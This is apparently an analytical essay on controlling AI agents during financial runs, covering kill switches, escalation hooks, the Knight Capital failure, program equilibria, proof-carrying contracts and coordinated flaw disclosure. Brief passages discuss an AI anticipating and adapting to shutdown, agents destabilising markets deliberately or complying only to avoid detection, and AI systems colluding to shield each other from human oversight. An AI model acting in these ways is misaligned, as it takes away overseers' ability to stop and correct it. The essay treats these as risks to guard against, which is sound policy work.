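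Monitoring systems at EU trading firms must raise an alert within five seconds of an unexpected event. Regulators must at all times be able to reach the staff who watch the algorithms, and firms must test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours. An official therefore has a legal right to reach someone at a firm at 3 a.m. The person on duty may be able to switch off an algorithm but probably can't promise that the firm will keep lending. ESMA (2026) has since published a briefing for national supervisors, who had been applying the rules inconsistently, for example on order limits and outsourced algorithms.

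US rules put more weight on stopping orders before they reach the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With few exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year. To show why the checks are needed, the SEC described a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the algorithm will have sent orders worth $720 million.

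Some US brokers use a form of escalation hook that they call a soft block. It holds an unusual order until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, recommends that a supervisor then check whether those reasons were good.

The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, announced rules in *Release Number 8331-20* that require exchanges to apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades. It lists kill switches among the tools the industry had already developed, along with "cancel-on-disconnect", which withdraws a firm's orders if its connection to the exchange fails. Here too, the default is to stop when contact is lost.

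None of these rules would cover Bank A's agent, because withdrawing a deposit is not an order on an exchange. The EU's AI Act applies beyond trading, and Article 14 requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them safely. Users must assign this oversight to competent people with the authority to do it. However, the Act's high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading or treasury work. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has also postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

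### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the best-documented test of whether people can stop a trading system in time. It took place on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

In the days before, a technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old program that no longer kept count of the shares it had traded. When customers' orders reached that server, it went on trading long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 small orders into four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

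From 8.01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The screen they were watching did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

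The technicians then looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those too. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The damage happened during working hours, with Knight's staff at their desks, because the system kept trading by default until someone stopped it.

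Knight was in one way an easier test than a bank run would be, because everyone there wanted the trades to stop as soon as they understood them, whereas Bank A's treasurer has to work out whether her agent is right. But Knight is weak evidence against hooks because it hardly had one. At the average pace, its unwanted position would have passed $2 million within a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight already used automatic shut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

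The rule requiring such controls was also in force by then. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March 2012, but it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that it complied, and nobody noticed the difference. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. FINRA still finds brokers that set their limits at unreasonable levels or raise them during the day without proper approval.

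Software can carry out an order to halt quickly. Suppose a firm's central control can halt any of its agents within 35 seconds of an order. That would be fast for a large company, but the algorithm in the SEC's example would send another $210 million of orders meanwhile. Automatic limits therefore have to limit the damage in the first minute, after which a person can decide about the rest. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the time somebody needs to decide to give the order, which took up most of the 45 minutes at Knight.

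### Would the treasurer's approval mean anything?

Brunnermeier points out that a bank can set the threshold for human approval so high that the agent acts unchecked when it matters most, or so low that people approve everything without looking.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 transfers a day. A threshold that catches 5% of them sends the treasurer 50 approval requests, which take two and a half hours at three minutes each. Almost all are harmless, so she gets into the habit of approving them. A threshold that catches 0.2% sends her two requests a day, which she might read. The number would jump in a crisis, though, because transfers that were routine last week would now trigger requests. Combining the requests would help, because she could decide once whether to keep withdrawing from other banks instead of answering 50 separate questions in ten minutes.

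FINRA's advice on soft blocks is useful here because having to write down a reason makes careless approval harder and gives a supervisor a record to check. A bank could also secretly add a few test requests that the treasurer should refuse. Nobody seems to have published figures on how well either method works with AI agents.

Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that approval requires understanding. If nobody can explain why the agent proposes an action, the person who authorises it "approves blindly", and the bank has someone to blame but no more control than before.

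This objection sets too high a standard for the treasurer when the action is large and simple. She needs to know what will happen if the agent gets $1 billion back from Bank B, and whether the other banks are likely to stay, but not why the agent wants the money. An official may know more than either she or the agent does about whether the other banks will stay. The bankers whom Gerald Corrigan phoned in October 1987 did not fully understand the crash, but they could still decide to keep lending. The objection is hard to answer when an agent makes thousands of small trades whose combined effect nobody can see. A hook on each trade would be useless in that case, and a limit on the total position would work better.

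### What a sudden stop can break

Firms often hedge a position by taking an opposite one to reduce their risk. Suppose a bank's agent buys $100 million of shares for a client and sells index futures to protect the bank while it holds them. If somebody shuts the agent off after it has bought all the shares but sold only half the futures, the bank is left with $50 million of unprotected shares. A 5% fall then costs it $2.5 million. Brunnermeier warns that shutting off AI trading in general could leave many hedges incomplete, set off demands for more collateral, and remove the programs that do most of the buying and selling. If the economy came to depend on those programs, he argues, the kill switch would be an illusion, because nobody would dare to use it.

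Danielsson (2025) agrees in *AI and financial stability* that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. He adds that several firms' systems may depend on each other, and that an AI system might anticipate an attempt to shut it down and adapt. That is a reason to keep the control outside the agent and under separate management, as with the order limits FMSB describes.

A gradual stop avoids some of the damage. Sultan Meghji, a former innovation chief at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends that a bank first slow an agent down, then restrict what it may do, then require a person's approval, and only then switch it off (quoted in American Banker, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). In the hedging example, the bank could forbid new purchases but let the agent finish selling the futures. EU rules already require trading firms to be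 able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

This answers the objection only for a single firm. If every bank's agents stopped on the same afternoon, even gradually, the remaining sellers would still need buyers. An escalation hook is safer than a kill switch in that situation because it can hold one dangerous action while the agent's other work continues.

### The price of waiting

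A bank that waits for its treasurer to decide may lose money to a faster bank, as the slower lenders to Archegos did. Danielsson therefore thinks a promise to always keep a human in the loop is usually not credible if letting AI act alone saves enough money.

The history of the US market access rule supports this worry and suggests a remedy. Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first. This could save customers time, and some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC's rule ended the practice by requiring every broker with market access to check orders before the trade, so no broker could attract customers by skipping the checks.

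A common rule on escalation could level the competition in the same way, and it would also reduce the expected loss from waiting. If every bank's agent holds overnight, Bank B is less likely to fail, so Bank A's average loss from waiting falls below $20 million. But a treasurer may take twenty minutes, while an automatic check takes a fraction of a second. Banks would therefore have a much stronger reason to avoid the rule than brokers had in 2010, for example by moving treasury work to a country without one.

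### How ready are the banks?

The Bank of England has asked people from banks, technology companies and universities to discuss these problems in a consortium. Members' views are their own, not Bank policy. In February 2026, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), they discussed how agents might shorten decision times enough to challenge escalation and kill switches. Some feared that using a kill switch to shut off a system might also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether any of this was new compared with ordinary algorithmic trading.

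By June, the members had turned to practical proposals. The second set of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a suggestion that firms should identify the type of failure, detect it from observable signals, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls chosen beforehand. Knight's staff, by contrast, searched for the cause before containing the damage. Members also observed that firms widely rely on a human in the loop, but that this may not be practical everywhere. They wanted more tests in which firms act out a failure. One group said supervisors should ask whether the whole system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can use them safely.

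A survey of 230 US bankers by the information company Wolters Kluwer, covering the first half of 2026, suggests that many banks are not ready for AI risks. Asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% named kill-switch procedures for stopping an AI system, and 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. These are shares of bankers rather than banks, and they don't support American Banker's headline, which adds them together to claim that 72% of banks lack these things. A bank's weakest area may still be adequate, and a banker whose bank was unprepared in every area could name only one.

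Consultants who spoke to American Banker worried more about whether banks would know when to use a switch than about whether they had one. Meghji said most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, said a bank must decide who has the authority, what the trigger is, what replaces the system, and who tells the regulator. He does not count a switch as a control until the bank has tested it in live operation.

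In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, revised its guidance on models but left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. A US bank that put an agent in charge of its deposits at other banks would therefore find little in that guidance, or in the trading rules, about when the agent must stop and ask a person.

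### Stopping the payment

An authority could also put the control in the payment system. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that an AI agent can do little on a large scale without access to money. Payments are easy to measure, and most pass through a few large banks, card networks and messaging systems. Governments already use those companies to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules.

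Denton suggests that authorities could require people to register accounts that agents control, limit how much these accounts can spend, and have unusual payments flagged for review. In a dangerous situation, they could deny the agents all service, which would work as a kill switch even if nobody could find or shut down the software. Authorities could relax the controls later if the fears proved exaggerated.

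This would not help much with Bank A's billion. If a payment system blocked the withdrawal, Bank B would fail to pay a creditor on time, and other creditors might take that as a sign that Bank B was failing. The proposal is better suited to runs in which the agents belong to depositors. A start-up whose agent moves its cash to whichever bank looks safest is neither a bank nor a broker, so the trading rules do not apply to it. Its bank may not know that software gave the instruction. If the start-up had registered the account, the bank or the payment system could hold any transfer above a set size until a person at the start-up confirmed it.

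An agent's payment would be as hard to define as an agent's trade. A finance chief might click to approve whatever the software suggests, which would make the payment look human. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency. Denton replies that they would still have to exchange it for ordinary money to buy most things, and that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few large exchanges that authorities can supervise. This reply is reasonable for an agent that wants to hire people or rent computers, but less convincing for a bank run, because a depositor who only wants to get out of a bank may be content to leave the money in a digital token for a week.

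An authority that used such a control to refuse payments would be giving an order, but if it only required a person to confirm them, the company would still make the decision and officials could try to persuade it. However, a bank with thousands of business customers would then have thousands of people confirming transfers on the same evening, and an official could phone only a few of them.

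## Can cooperation be committed to before the crisis?

An official who cannot reach enough people on the evening of a run might do better to ask for their commitments months earlier. A firm can commit its AI agents to certain behavior in a crisis, and an authority can commit to lend or buy assets when a set condition is met. But both then have to decide what to do before they know the facts of the crisis.

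### Holding back if enough others do

A bank that promises unconditionally to leave its money in place may turn out to be the only one that does. It can avoid this with a conditional commitment, such as "we will stay if firms with at least 65% of the market promise the same". In the run-or-stay game with a resilience, θ, of 0.4, a bank loses nothing by signing, because a 65% share is enough to rule out a crisis. If the signers hold less than that, the promise lapses and everyone is free to leave.

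Such promises are fragile because they are all-or-nothing. Suppose ten banks each hold a tenth of the market and θ is again 0.4, so seven of them have to stay. If exactly seven sign, each on condition that seven do, one dropout releases the other six. Lowering the condition to six would keep them bound but no longer protect them, because the remaining four could cause a crisis on their own. An official would therefore want eight or nine signatures, and the extra ones are much easier to look for in a quiet year.

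In this game, once enough firms have signed, each signer does better by keeping its commitment than by breaking it. Archegos's brokers, by contrast, could each do better by selling while the others waited, so each needed a way to check that the others were waiting.

### Programs that read each other

The brokers' problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Suppose two brokers hold the same shares from a failed fund. The table shows what each earns, with broker A's payoff first, using the traditional numbers for this game.

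| | B waits | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sells | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by selling, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell and earn 1, although they could have had 3.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program as text. A broker could submit this one: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, sell." If both brokers submit it, both wait and earn 3. If B submits anything else, A's program sells and B earns at most 1. Neither broker can gain by switching to another program, which is what Tennenholtz means by a program equilibrium. (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in a paper also called *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea back to Howard in 1988.)

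Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. Each program compares all the others with itself, and if one differs, the rest make the moves that hurt its owner most. This rule would work very badly for a standstill, because one broker's sale would make all the others sell. A program that waits as long as enough others match it would be safer, though a small broker could then sell without being punished.

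Comparing text is also a crude test, since one extra space would make two programs differ and set off the sale. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does. Simulation treats programs that behave alike the same way, but two programs that each begin by running the other may never finish.

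Another design waits only if it can prove that the other program will wait too. When two copies of it meet, both find the proof and wait, provided they search long enough. This is surprising, because each needs a proof about the other before it can act, but it follows from a theorem of mathematical logic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out this result and confirms it with a computer proof checker. Such a program is also hard to exploit, because it never waits for a program that is going to sell.

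Readable programs make waiting possible but don't guarantee it, because two programs that always sell are also an equilibrium. Somebody still has to suggest which program everyone should submit, and an authority could do that long before a crisis.

### Checking a promise without reading the agent

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that readable programs add nothing if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing. The brokers then both sell again. Testing a rival's agent on sample crises does not solve this problem, because the agent can behave differently in any case outside the sample. Tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell them from a real crisis. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency led to more cooperation.

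A bank's agent is much harder to read than a two-line program. It may depend on billions of learned numbers that even its owner cannot interpret, and the bank is unlikely to want to show its trading methods to a competitor. The owner could also change the code after the inspection, a problem that *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises.

AI could do some of the code reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could tell from the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the names in the code were scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate near one in eight would be too high for a standstill with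 a thin margin, and these strategies were tiny compared with a trading agent. In another experiment, language models wrote programs after reading their opponent's previous one. It is mildly encouraging that the models instructed to deceive tried feints but did not do much better than their opponents.

Controlling an agent's actions may be easier than working out what it intends. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that an agent must supply, with every action, a mathematical proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. Separate software, called the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Both parties can verify which version of the Airlock is running without seeing inside the agent.

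Suppose Bank A has contracted to keep at least $900 million of its $1 billion deposit at Bank B until noon on Thursday. Its agent can withdraw $50 million, because $950 million would remain. If it then asks for another $100 million, only $850 million would remain, so there is no valid proof that the withdrawal complies with the contract, and the money stays. The limit works like the order checks that FMSB describes, except that Bank B can confirm it is in place. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the descriptions of its tools are accurate.

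The contract's terms can still be wrong, as they acknowledge. If the contract covers deposits but not Bank B's bonds, the agent can sell the bonds. Bank A's treasurer might also move the deposit through a system that the Airlock does not control. The method so far covers one agent under one contract, whereas a conditional standstill depends on what a dozen other firms have done.

### Restraint as part of the agent's goal

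A contract limits what an agent can do, but firms could also try to change what it aims for. Breeden suggests using the Bank of England's market simulations to explore whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. The run-or-stay game illustrates what this might achieve. With c = 1 and b = 2, agents with nearly exact information all run when resilience θ is below 0.5. Suppose every agent's objective also counts running as a loss of 0.4. An agent then stays if it puts the chance of no crisis above (1 − 0.4)/2, or 0.3, and the crisis threshold also falls to 0.3. If only half the market has such agents, Danielsson and Uthemann's general formula gives a threshold of 0.4, so a system with a resilience of 0.35 would fail, although it would survive if every agent had the changed objective.

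No bank has much reason to adopt the penalty first, because one bank's penalty hardly moves the threshold but makes that bank's agent withdraw later than the bank would like. Each bank would prefer that the others adopt it, so the penalty probably requires a rule or a conditional commitment among the banks. Someone would also have to define the penalty so that an agent could not avoid it by calling a withdrawal something else.

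In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, Hall (2024) worried that a trading agent might learn that unstable markets are profitable and then make shocks worse on purpose. Anthropic had reported in 2022 that it could train a model to respect a written "constitution", and Hall suggested that regulators or exchanges could require trading agents to learn their rulebooks in the same way. He doubted this requirement was necessary, because managers already answer for what their algorithms do and should be using the rulebook anyway.

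Hall did not expect one round of training to be enough. A neural network can lose what it learned earlier when it learns something new, so managers would have to keep reinforcing the rules. They would also have to test whether the agent values compliance itself or only "not getting caught". But withdrawing a deposit is legal, so even an agent that had learned today's market-abuse rules perfectly could start a bank run without breaking any of them.

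Brunnermeier, drawing on a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, offers a third possibility for authorities that want to avoid blunt rules. Designers would deliberately leave the agent's objective incomplete. The agent would treat its instructions as evidence of what people want and try to infer the rest from how the regulator and the central bank behave. Because it would be unsure of its goal, it would have a reason to let a person decide.

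An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent is considering a withdrawal that has an 80% chance of being worth $10 million and a 20% chance of doing $20 million of damage. Acting alone is worth $4 million on average. Asking a person who can tell which case it is, and who forbids the bad one, is worth $8 million on average. An agent that felt certain the withdrawal was good would see no benefit in asking. But if waiting for the answer costs $5 million, asking is worth only $3 million, and even the uncertain agent acts alone. This kind of deference is therefore weakest in a fast run, unless a standstill has already reduced the cost of waiting.

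It is also unclear what such an agent would learn from officials' behaviour. Their unpredictability in a crisis might usefully keep it unsure whether they will intervene. Or it might infer from central banks' interventions in 2008 and 2023 that they will always step in.

### How would an agent know that a request is genuine?

Suppose that at 8 p.m. Bank A's agent receives a request, apparently from the central bank, to hold all withdrawals until morning. If the request is real, ignoring it may help start a run. But a competitor that wanted to withdraw first could have forged it.

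A digital signature is the obvious defence. The central bank signs the message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The signed text should include the time, the firms it applies to and when it expires, or somebody could resend last year's request. Brunnermeier points out that a signature shows where a message came from but doesn't show whether it is true, and that thieves and forgers may still get round it. An official could also sign a bluff, such as a claim that seven banks had agreed to hold when only four had. Agents that discovered this would have good reason to ignore the central bank's next message.

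A firm can also limit the harm a forged message could do. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a design for agents that generate programs. The system uses the agent's task and its owner's policy to decide what the agent may do, without looking at incoming messages, so no message can widen the agent's powers. A bank could also let official messages narrow those powers but not widen them. The worst a forger could then do is freeze the agent until the message expires. But a genuine official who wanted extra lending would still have to call a person.

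Ending a standstill raises the same problem. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models in a group chat recognize who can release them from a promise. When another participant tried to release them without the right to do so, two of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, responded correctly in only 11% and 17% of runs. With a written policy on who could release them, they reached 75% and 83%. A standstill therefore ought to name the people who can end it. The models still failed in around one in five runs with the policy, which is a good reason to put the check in separate software.

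### Cooperation that looks like a cartel

A program that keeps its price high as long as its rivals do the same is also acting like a member of a cartel. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, which they want to prevent because they worry about AI systems protecting each other from human oversight.

Measures that would stop agents colluding would also make honest conditional commitments harder. Besides random clearing times, Brunnermeier recommends less detailed public data, so that agents cannot easily watch and punish each other. He also suggests that regulators require firms to use different kinds of AI and hold them liable for collusive outcomes without proof of intent. Brokers who agreed to sell a failed fund's shares slowly might then find it harder to see who was cheating, and could be liable for the higher price they achieved.

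Firms can at least seek clearance more easily before a crisis than during one. A competition authority could examine a written commitment in detail, and a legislature could exempt it from competition law. Both would probably be more willing to accept a commitment that covers withdrawals but not prices, starts only on an official signal and ends within a day or two. It would also help if firms sent their commitments to the central bank, which could announce the total without showing competitors each other's plans.

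### A price floor

The authorities can also commit in advance to providing support. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose automatic facilities, which lend cash or securities without anyone's approval once a market indicator reaches a preset level. They argue that agents that knew about these facilities beforehand would be less likely to run, because strategies that pay off only after a large fall in prices would no longer be worth trying.

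Suppose a fund owns a sound bond that will repay 100. It can sell now for 95. If it waits and other investors sell, its customers will demand their money back and it will have to sell at 70. The central bank promises to buy the bond at a fixed floor price.

| Floor | Fund waits, others stay | Fund waits, others sell | Waiting pays if the chance that others stay is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 83% |
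| 85 | 100 | 85 | 67% |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 50% |
| 95 | 100 | 95 | 0% |

With a floor of 95, the fund cannot lose by waiting, whatever other investors do. If every investor believes the central bank's promise, nobody sells and the bank buys nothing. A lower floor helps less but still discourages speculators. A speculator who sells borrowed bonds at 95, hoping to buy them back at 70, stands to make 25 per bond, but a floor of 90 limits the gain to 5.

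However, the central bank has to be right about what the bond is worth. If the borrower is in real trouble and the bond is worth only 60, a central bank that has promised to pay 90 loses 30 on each one, or $3 billion on bonds with a face value of $10 billion.

A floor also rewards risk-taking long before any crisis. Suppose a riskier bond costs 100 and will be worth either 115 or 75 in a year, with equal chances. Its average value is 95, so a sensible investor wouldn't buy it. With a floor of 90, the public pays the investor 15 if the bond falls to 75. The investor then ends up with either 115 or 90, an average of 102.5, so buying becomes profitable.

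Borrowing makes this worse, because the floor removes the lenders' reason to be careful as well as the investor's. An investor with $10 million can now borrow $90 million to buy $100 million of these bonds, and the lenders feel safe because the bonds can always be sold for $90 million. Without the floor, the lenders would lose $15 million in the bad case, so they would insist on lending less.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest reducing this moral hazard with collateral arranged in advance and with haircuts, which means lending less than the collateral is worth. With a 10% haircut, a bond valued at 90 would secure a loan of 81. The haircut protects the central bank, but a fund that must pay out 95 tonight would still be 14 short and have a reason to sell early. They also think the facilities may have to be open to large firms that are not banks, such as hedge funds. That would have covered a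 fund like LTCM, but it would also extend public support to firms that regulators supervise much less closely.

An automatic loan is no faster than any other unless the collateral is already in place. Silicon Valley Bank had assets the Fed could have lent against, but it could not move them in time.

### Official and private AI on the same line

Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links between official and private AI systems. An authority could use these links to learn at what point the firms' systems would all start selling, which could help it decide where to set the trigger for an automatic facility. The Systemic Risk Centre note calls such links "technically straightforward". Authorities in several countries could also train a shared model without pooling confidential data, because each would train it on its own records and share only the resulting parameters.

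A link could also collect conditional promises. A central system could ask ten banks at once how many of the others would have to stay for them to stay too, check whether the answers are compatible, and announce the result within seconds. An official who phones the banks in turn can't tell the first one what the other nine will do.

Once the answers affect what the authority does, though, firms have a reason to distort them. A bank that wants an emergency loan would benefit from having its agent report that the bank is about to run. Binding promises would be harder to misuse than forecasts, because a bank that had promised to stay would have to stay.

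Danielsson and Uthemann go further and imagine a central bank AI that watches for trouble, tests possible responses over these links and carries out the best one, either on its own or under human supervision. This would be fast, but it would also hand the public authority's side of the decision to software, leaving a worried bank with no one to persuade.

### Should the rules be predictable?

Danielsson and Uthemann want agents to know exactly when help will come, but Brunnermeier fears that agents would exploit this knowledge. The more predictable a central bank is, the safer markets look and the more firms borrow, until the system is so fragile that the central bank has to support it. Large firms could also arrange their positions so that a shortage of capital looked like a shortage of cash.

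Brunnermeier prefers strict, blunt rules, though he admits that they "tax good and bad risk alike". He thinks finely tuned rules offer more to exploit, and that capable agents would find the pattern in officials' choices if authorities went back to discretion. Where a central bank still wants to keep firms guessing, he thinks it should choose genuinely at random within limits it has announced.

Brunnermeier and Danielsson and Uthemann are closer than they sound. A rule such as "We lend to any firm on the list, against government bonds, at a penalty rate and with a 10% haircut" is blunt enough for Brunnermeier and clear enough for Danielsson and Uthemann. They disagree about using an AI to pick the best response, which is the kind of complicated rule Brunnermeier warns against, and about whether firms should know the exact level of support.

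The bond examples suggest that randomizing the floor would help only a little. Suppose the central bank will set its floor at 88, 92 or 96 with equal probability, instead of fixing it at 92. Lenders who want to be certain of repayment will lend only 88 against each bond, so investors can borrow somewhat less. But the average floor is still 92, so the risky bond is still worth 103.5 on average to someone who pays 100 for it, and the subsidy is no smaller. Charging firms for access to the support, or requiring them to hold more capital, would deal with the subsidy more directly.

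Neither side has tested its rule on agents, so the argument still turns on whether agents would misread officials or outmanoeuvre them.

### When nobody foresaw the crisis

A trigger can miss a crisis or go off when it shouldn't. A facility that buys bonds when their prices fall suddenly would probably have missed Silicon Valley Bank, whose bonds had lost value gradually. It might also buy heavily when prices fall for a good reason, such as news that a borrower cannot pay.

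Danielsson and Uthemann argue that every crisis is different and that officials cannot predict their own reactions. If so, it is hard to see how officials could write down the right reaction years ahead. But Danielsson and Uthemann also say that all crises grow from the same weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress, and positions that nobody can see. A rule for lending cash against good collateral deals with the rush for cash, whatever started it. It does much less for a bank that is losing money, as First Republic was in April 2023.

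Judgement mattered even in the successful cases. In 1998 William McDonough sent LTCM's creditors away for two hours because a private buyer had appeared. A rule requiring the creditors to pay once the fund's losses passed a certain level would have applied even though there was a buyer.

A commitment that only gives people more time leaves room for such decisions. Suppose a dozen banks have agreed to keep their deposits with each other until noon the next day if the central bank sends a signed request. If the request turns out to be a mistake, the banks have gone a night without those deposits, which may be costly for a bank that needed the cash but is unlikely to ruin it. If the trouble is one nobody foresaw, people have until noon to work out what it is. By contrast, a price floor triggered by mistake can cost billions, and officials cannot withdraw it without making their next promise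 less credible. The stay on derivatives and the Vienna letters both gave people time without settling who would finally bear the losses.

A price floor gives investors a reason to wait, whereas the prospect of a standstill may drive them out early. Authorities could combine the two by pairing a short standstill with automatic loans, against collateral already in place, for any firm that needs cash before the standstill ends. A firm that knew it could borrow overnight would have less reason to fear being trapped. The loans would be smaller and shorter than a promise to buy everything at a fixed price, so a mistake would cost the public less.

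The standstill still has to end at noon, and agents may start to position themselves before then. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes binding commitments enforced by computer chips, suggests that the parties renew well before the old commitment expires, so that everyone learns early if one of them plans to leave. For the banks, that might mean renewing at 6 a.m. If one bank did not renew, an official would have six hours to call it, but the other banks' agents would have the same six hours to prepare to sell.

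## Does persuasion still work in cyber incidents and among AI developers?

Software firms, like banks, sometimes have to hold back together. When someone finds a dangerous flaw in widely used software, the firms that can repair it usually keep the flaw secret until the repair is ready, then release the repair at the same time. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, relies on persuasion because nobody can order every software maker to stay quiet. In 2026, US officials and AI companies also had to coordinate over what new AI models could do.

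### The 2008 repair of the internet's address system

The domain name system (DNS) turns a web address into the number of the computer that holds the site. Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a way to feed it false answers, so someone who typed their bank's address could land on a thief's copy of the site. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), he phoned Paul Vixie, whose nonprofit organisation maintained the most common DNS software, and convinced him in under a minute.

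The flaw was in the design of DNS, so nearly every maker's product had it. Any maker could have patched its own product first, but attackers often study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The first release would therefore have exposed the other makers' customers and forced those makers to rush. ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008) reported that sixteen researchers met at Microsoft on 31 March and agreed that all the makers had to release their patches together. Some people had flown in without knowing what the flaw was.

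CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws, then contacted about 150 makers. It first asked which of them wrote their own DNS software, without saying why, and sent technical details and a timetable in a second round. The dates below come from *Responsible Disclosure*, a presentation by CERT's Sid Faber (2008).

| Stage | Dates in 2008 | Time |
|---|---|---|
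| Makers prepare the repair in secret | 31 March to 8 July | 14 weeks |
| Repair is out, details still secret | 8 to 21 July | 13 days |
| Details are out, no public attack code | 21 to 23 July | 2 days |
| Attack code is public, no confirmed attack | 23 to 30 July | 7 days |

Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for 30 days after the patch came out, but they held off for only 13. Some researchers doubted him because he had given no details, and system administrators were reluctant to change something so important without knowing why. He won over two of the doubters in a conference call. Then Halvar Flake, a German researcher, read a few basic texts and published a guess, and a full explanation soon appeared on the website of a company that employed one of those two doubters. The company took it down, but too late to keep the flaw secret.

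Kaminsky could hardly have told fewer people about the DNS flaw. Schneier points out in *The DNS Vulnerability* that firms like Microsoft and Cisco would not have believed him without a description of it. Kaminsky had to share the secret with each firm he wanted to persuade, whereas an official who phones a bank about a run can rely on facts that everyone can see.

The attacks began before everyone had installed the patch. Among home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend but barely fell in the second week. In a sample of servers, the share started at 62% and fell more slowly. Most of the patching happened within a month, yet 20–25% of systems remained vulnerable. Faber nevertheless concluded that the approach had worked. The 14 weeks of secrecy added little risk, and the planned 30 days of silence would have been long enough.

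### What AI does to the timetable

AI models can now do much of the work that set the pace in 2008. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model needs the right tools and access but doesn't need a person to guide each step. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, in about 60 hours.

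Repairs are not keeping up with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic publishes a ledger of these flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to the software's maintainers. That is a recorded repair rate of about 4%, though the ledger may be missing some fixes. The DNS repair took a secret meeting and 14 weeks of preparation for a single flaw, and nobody could organise the same effort for each of about 5,000 flaws.

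Exploitation could speed up too. In 2008, attack code appeared two days after the details became public. A model like Astra might be able to work out the details from the repair on the day the repair is released, in which case Kaminsky's 13 days of silence would help very little. So far, attackers have not exploited a larger share of flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). But because the total has doubled, a steady share still means about twice as many exploited flaws.

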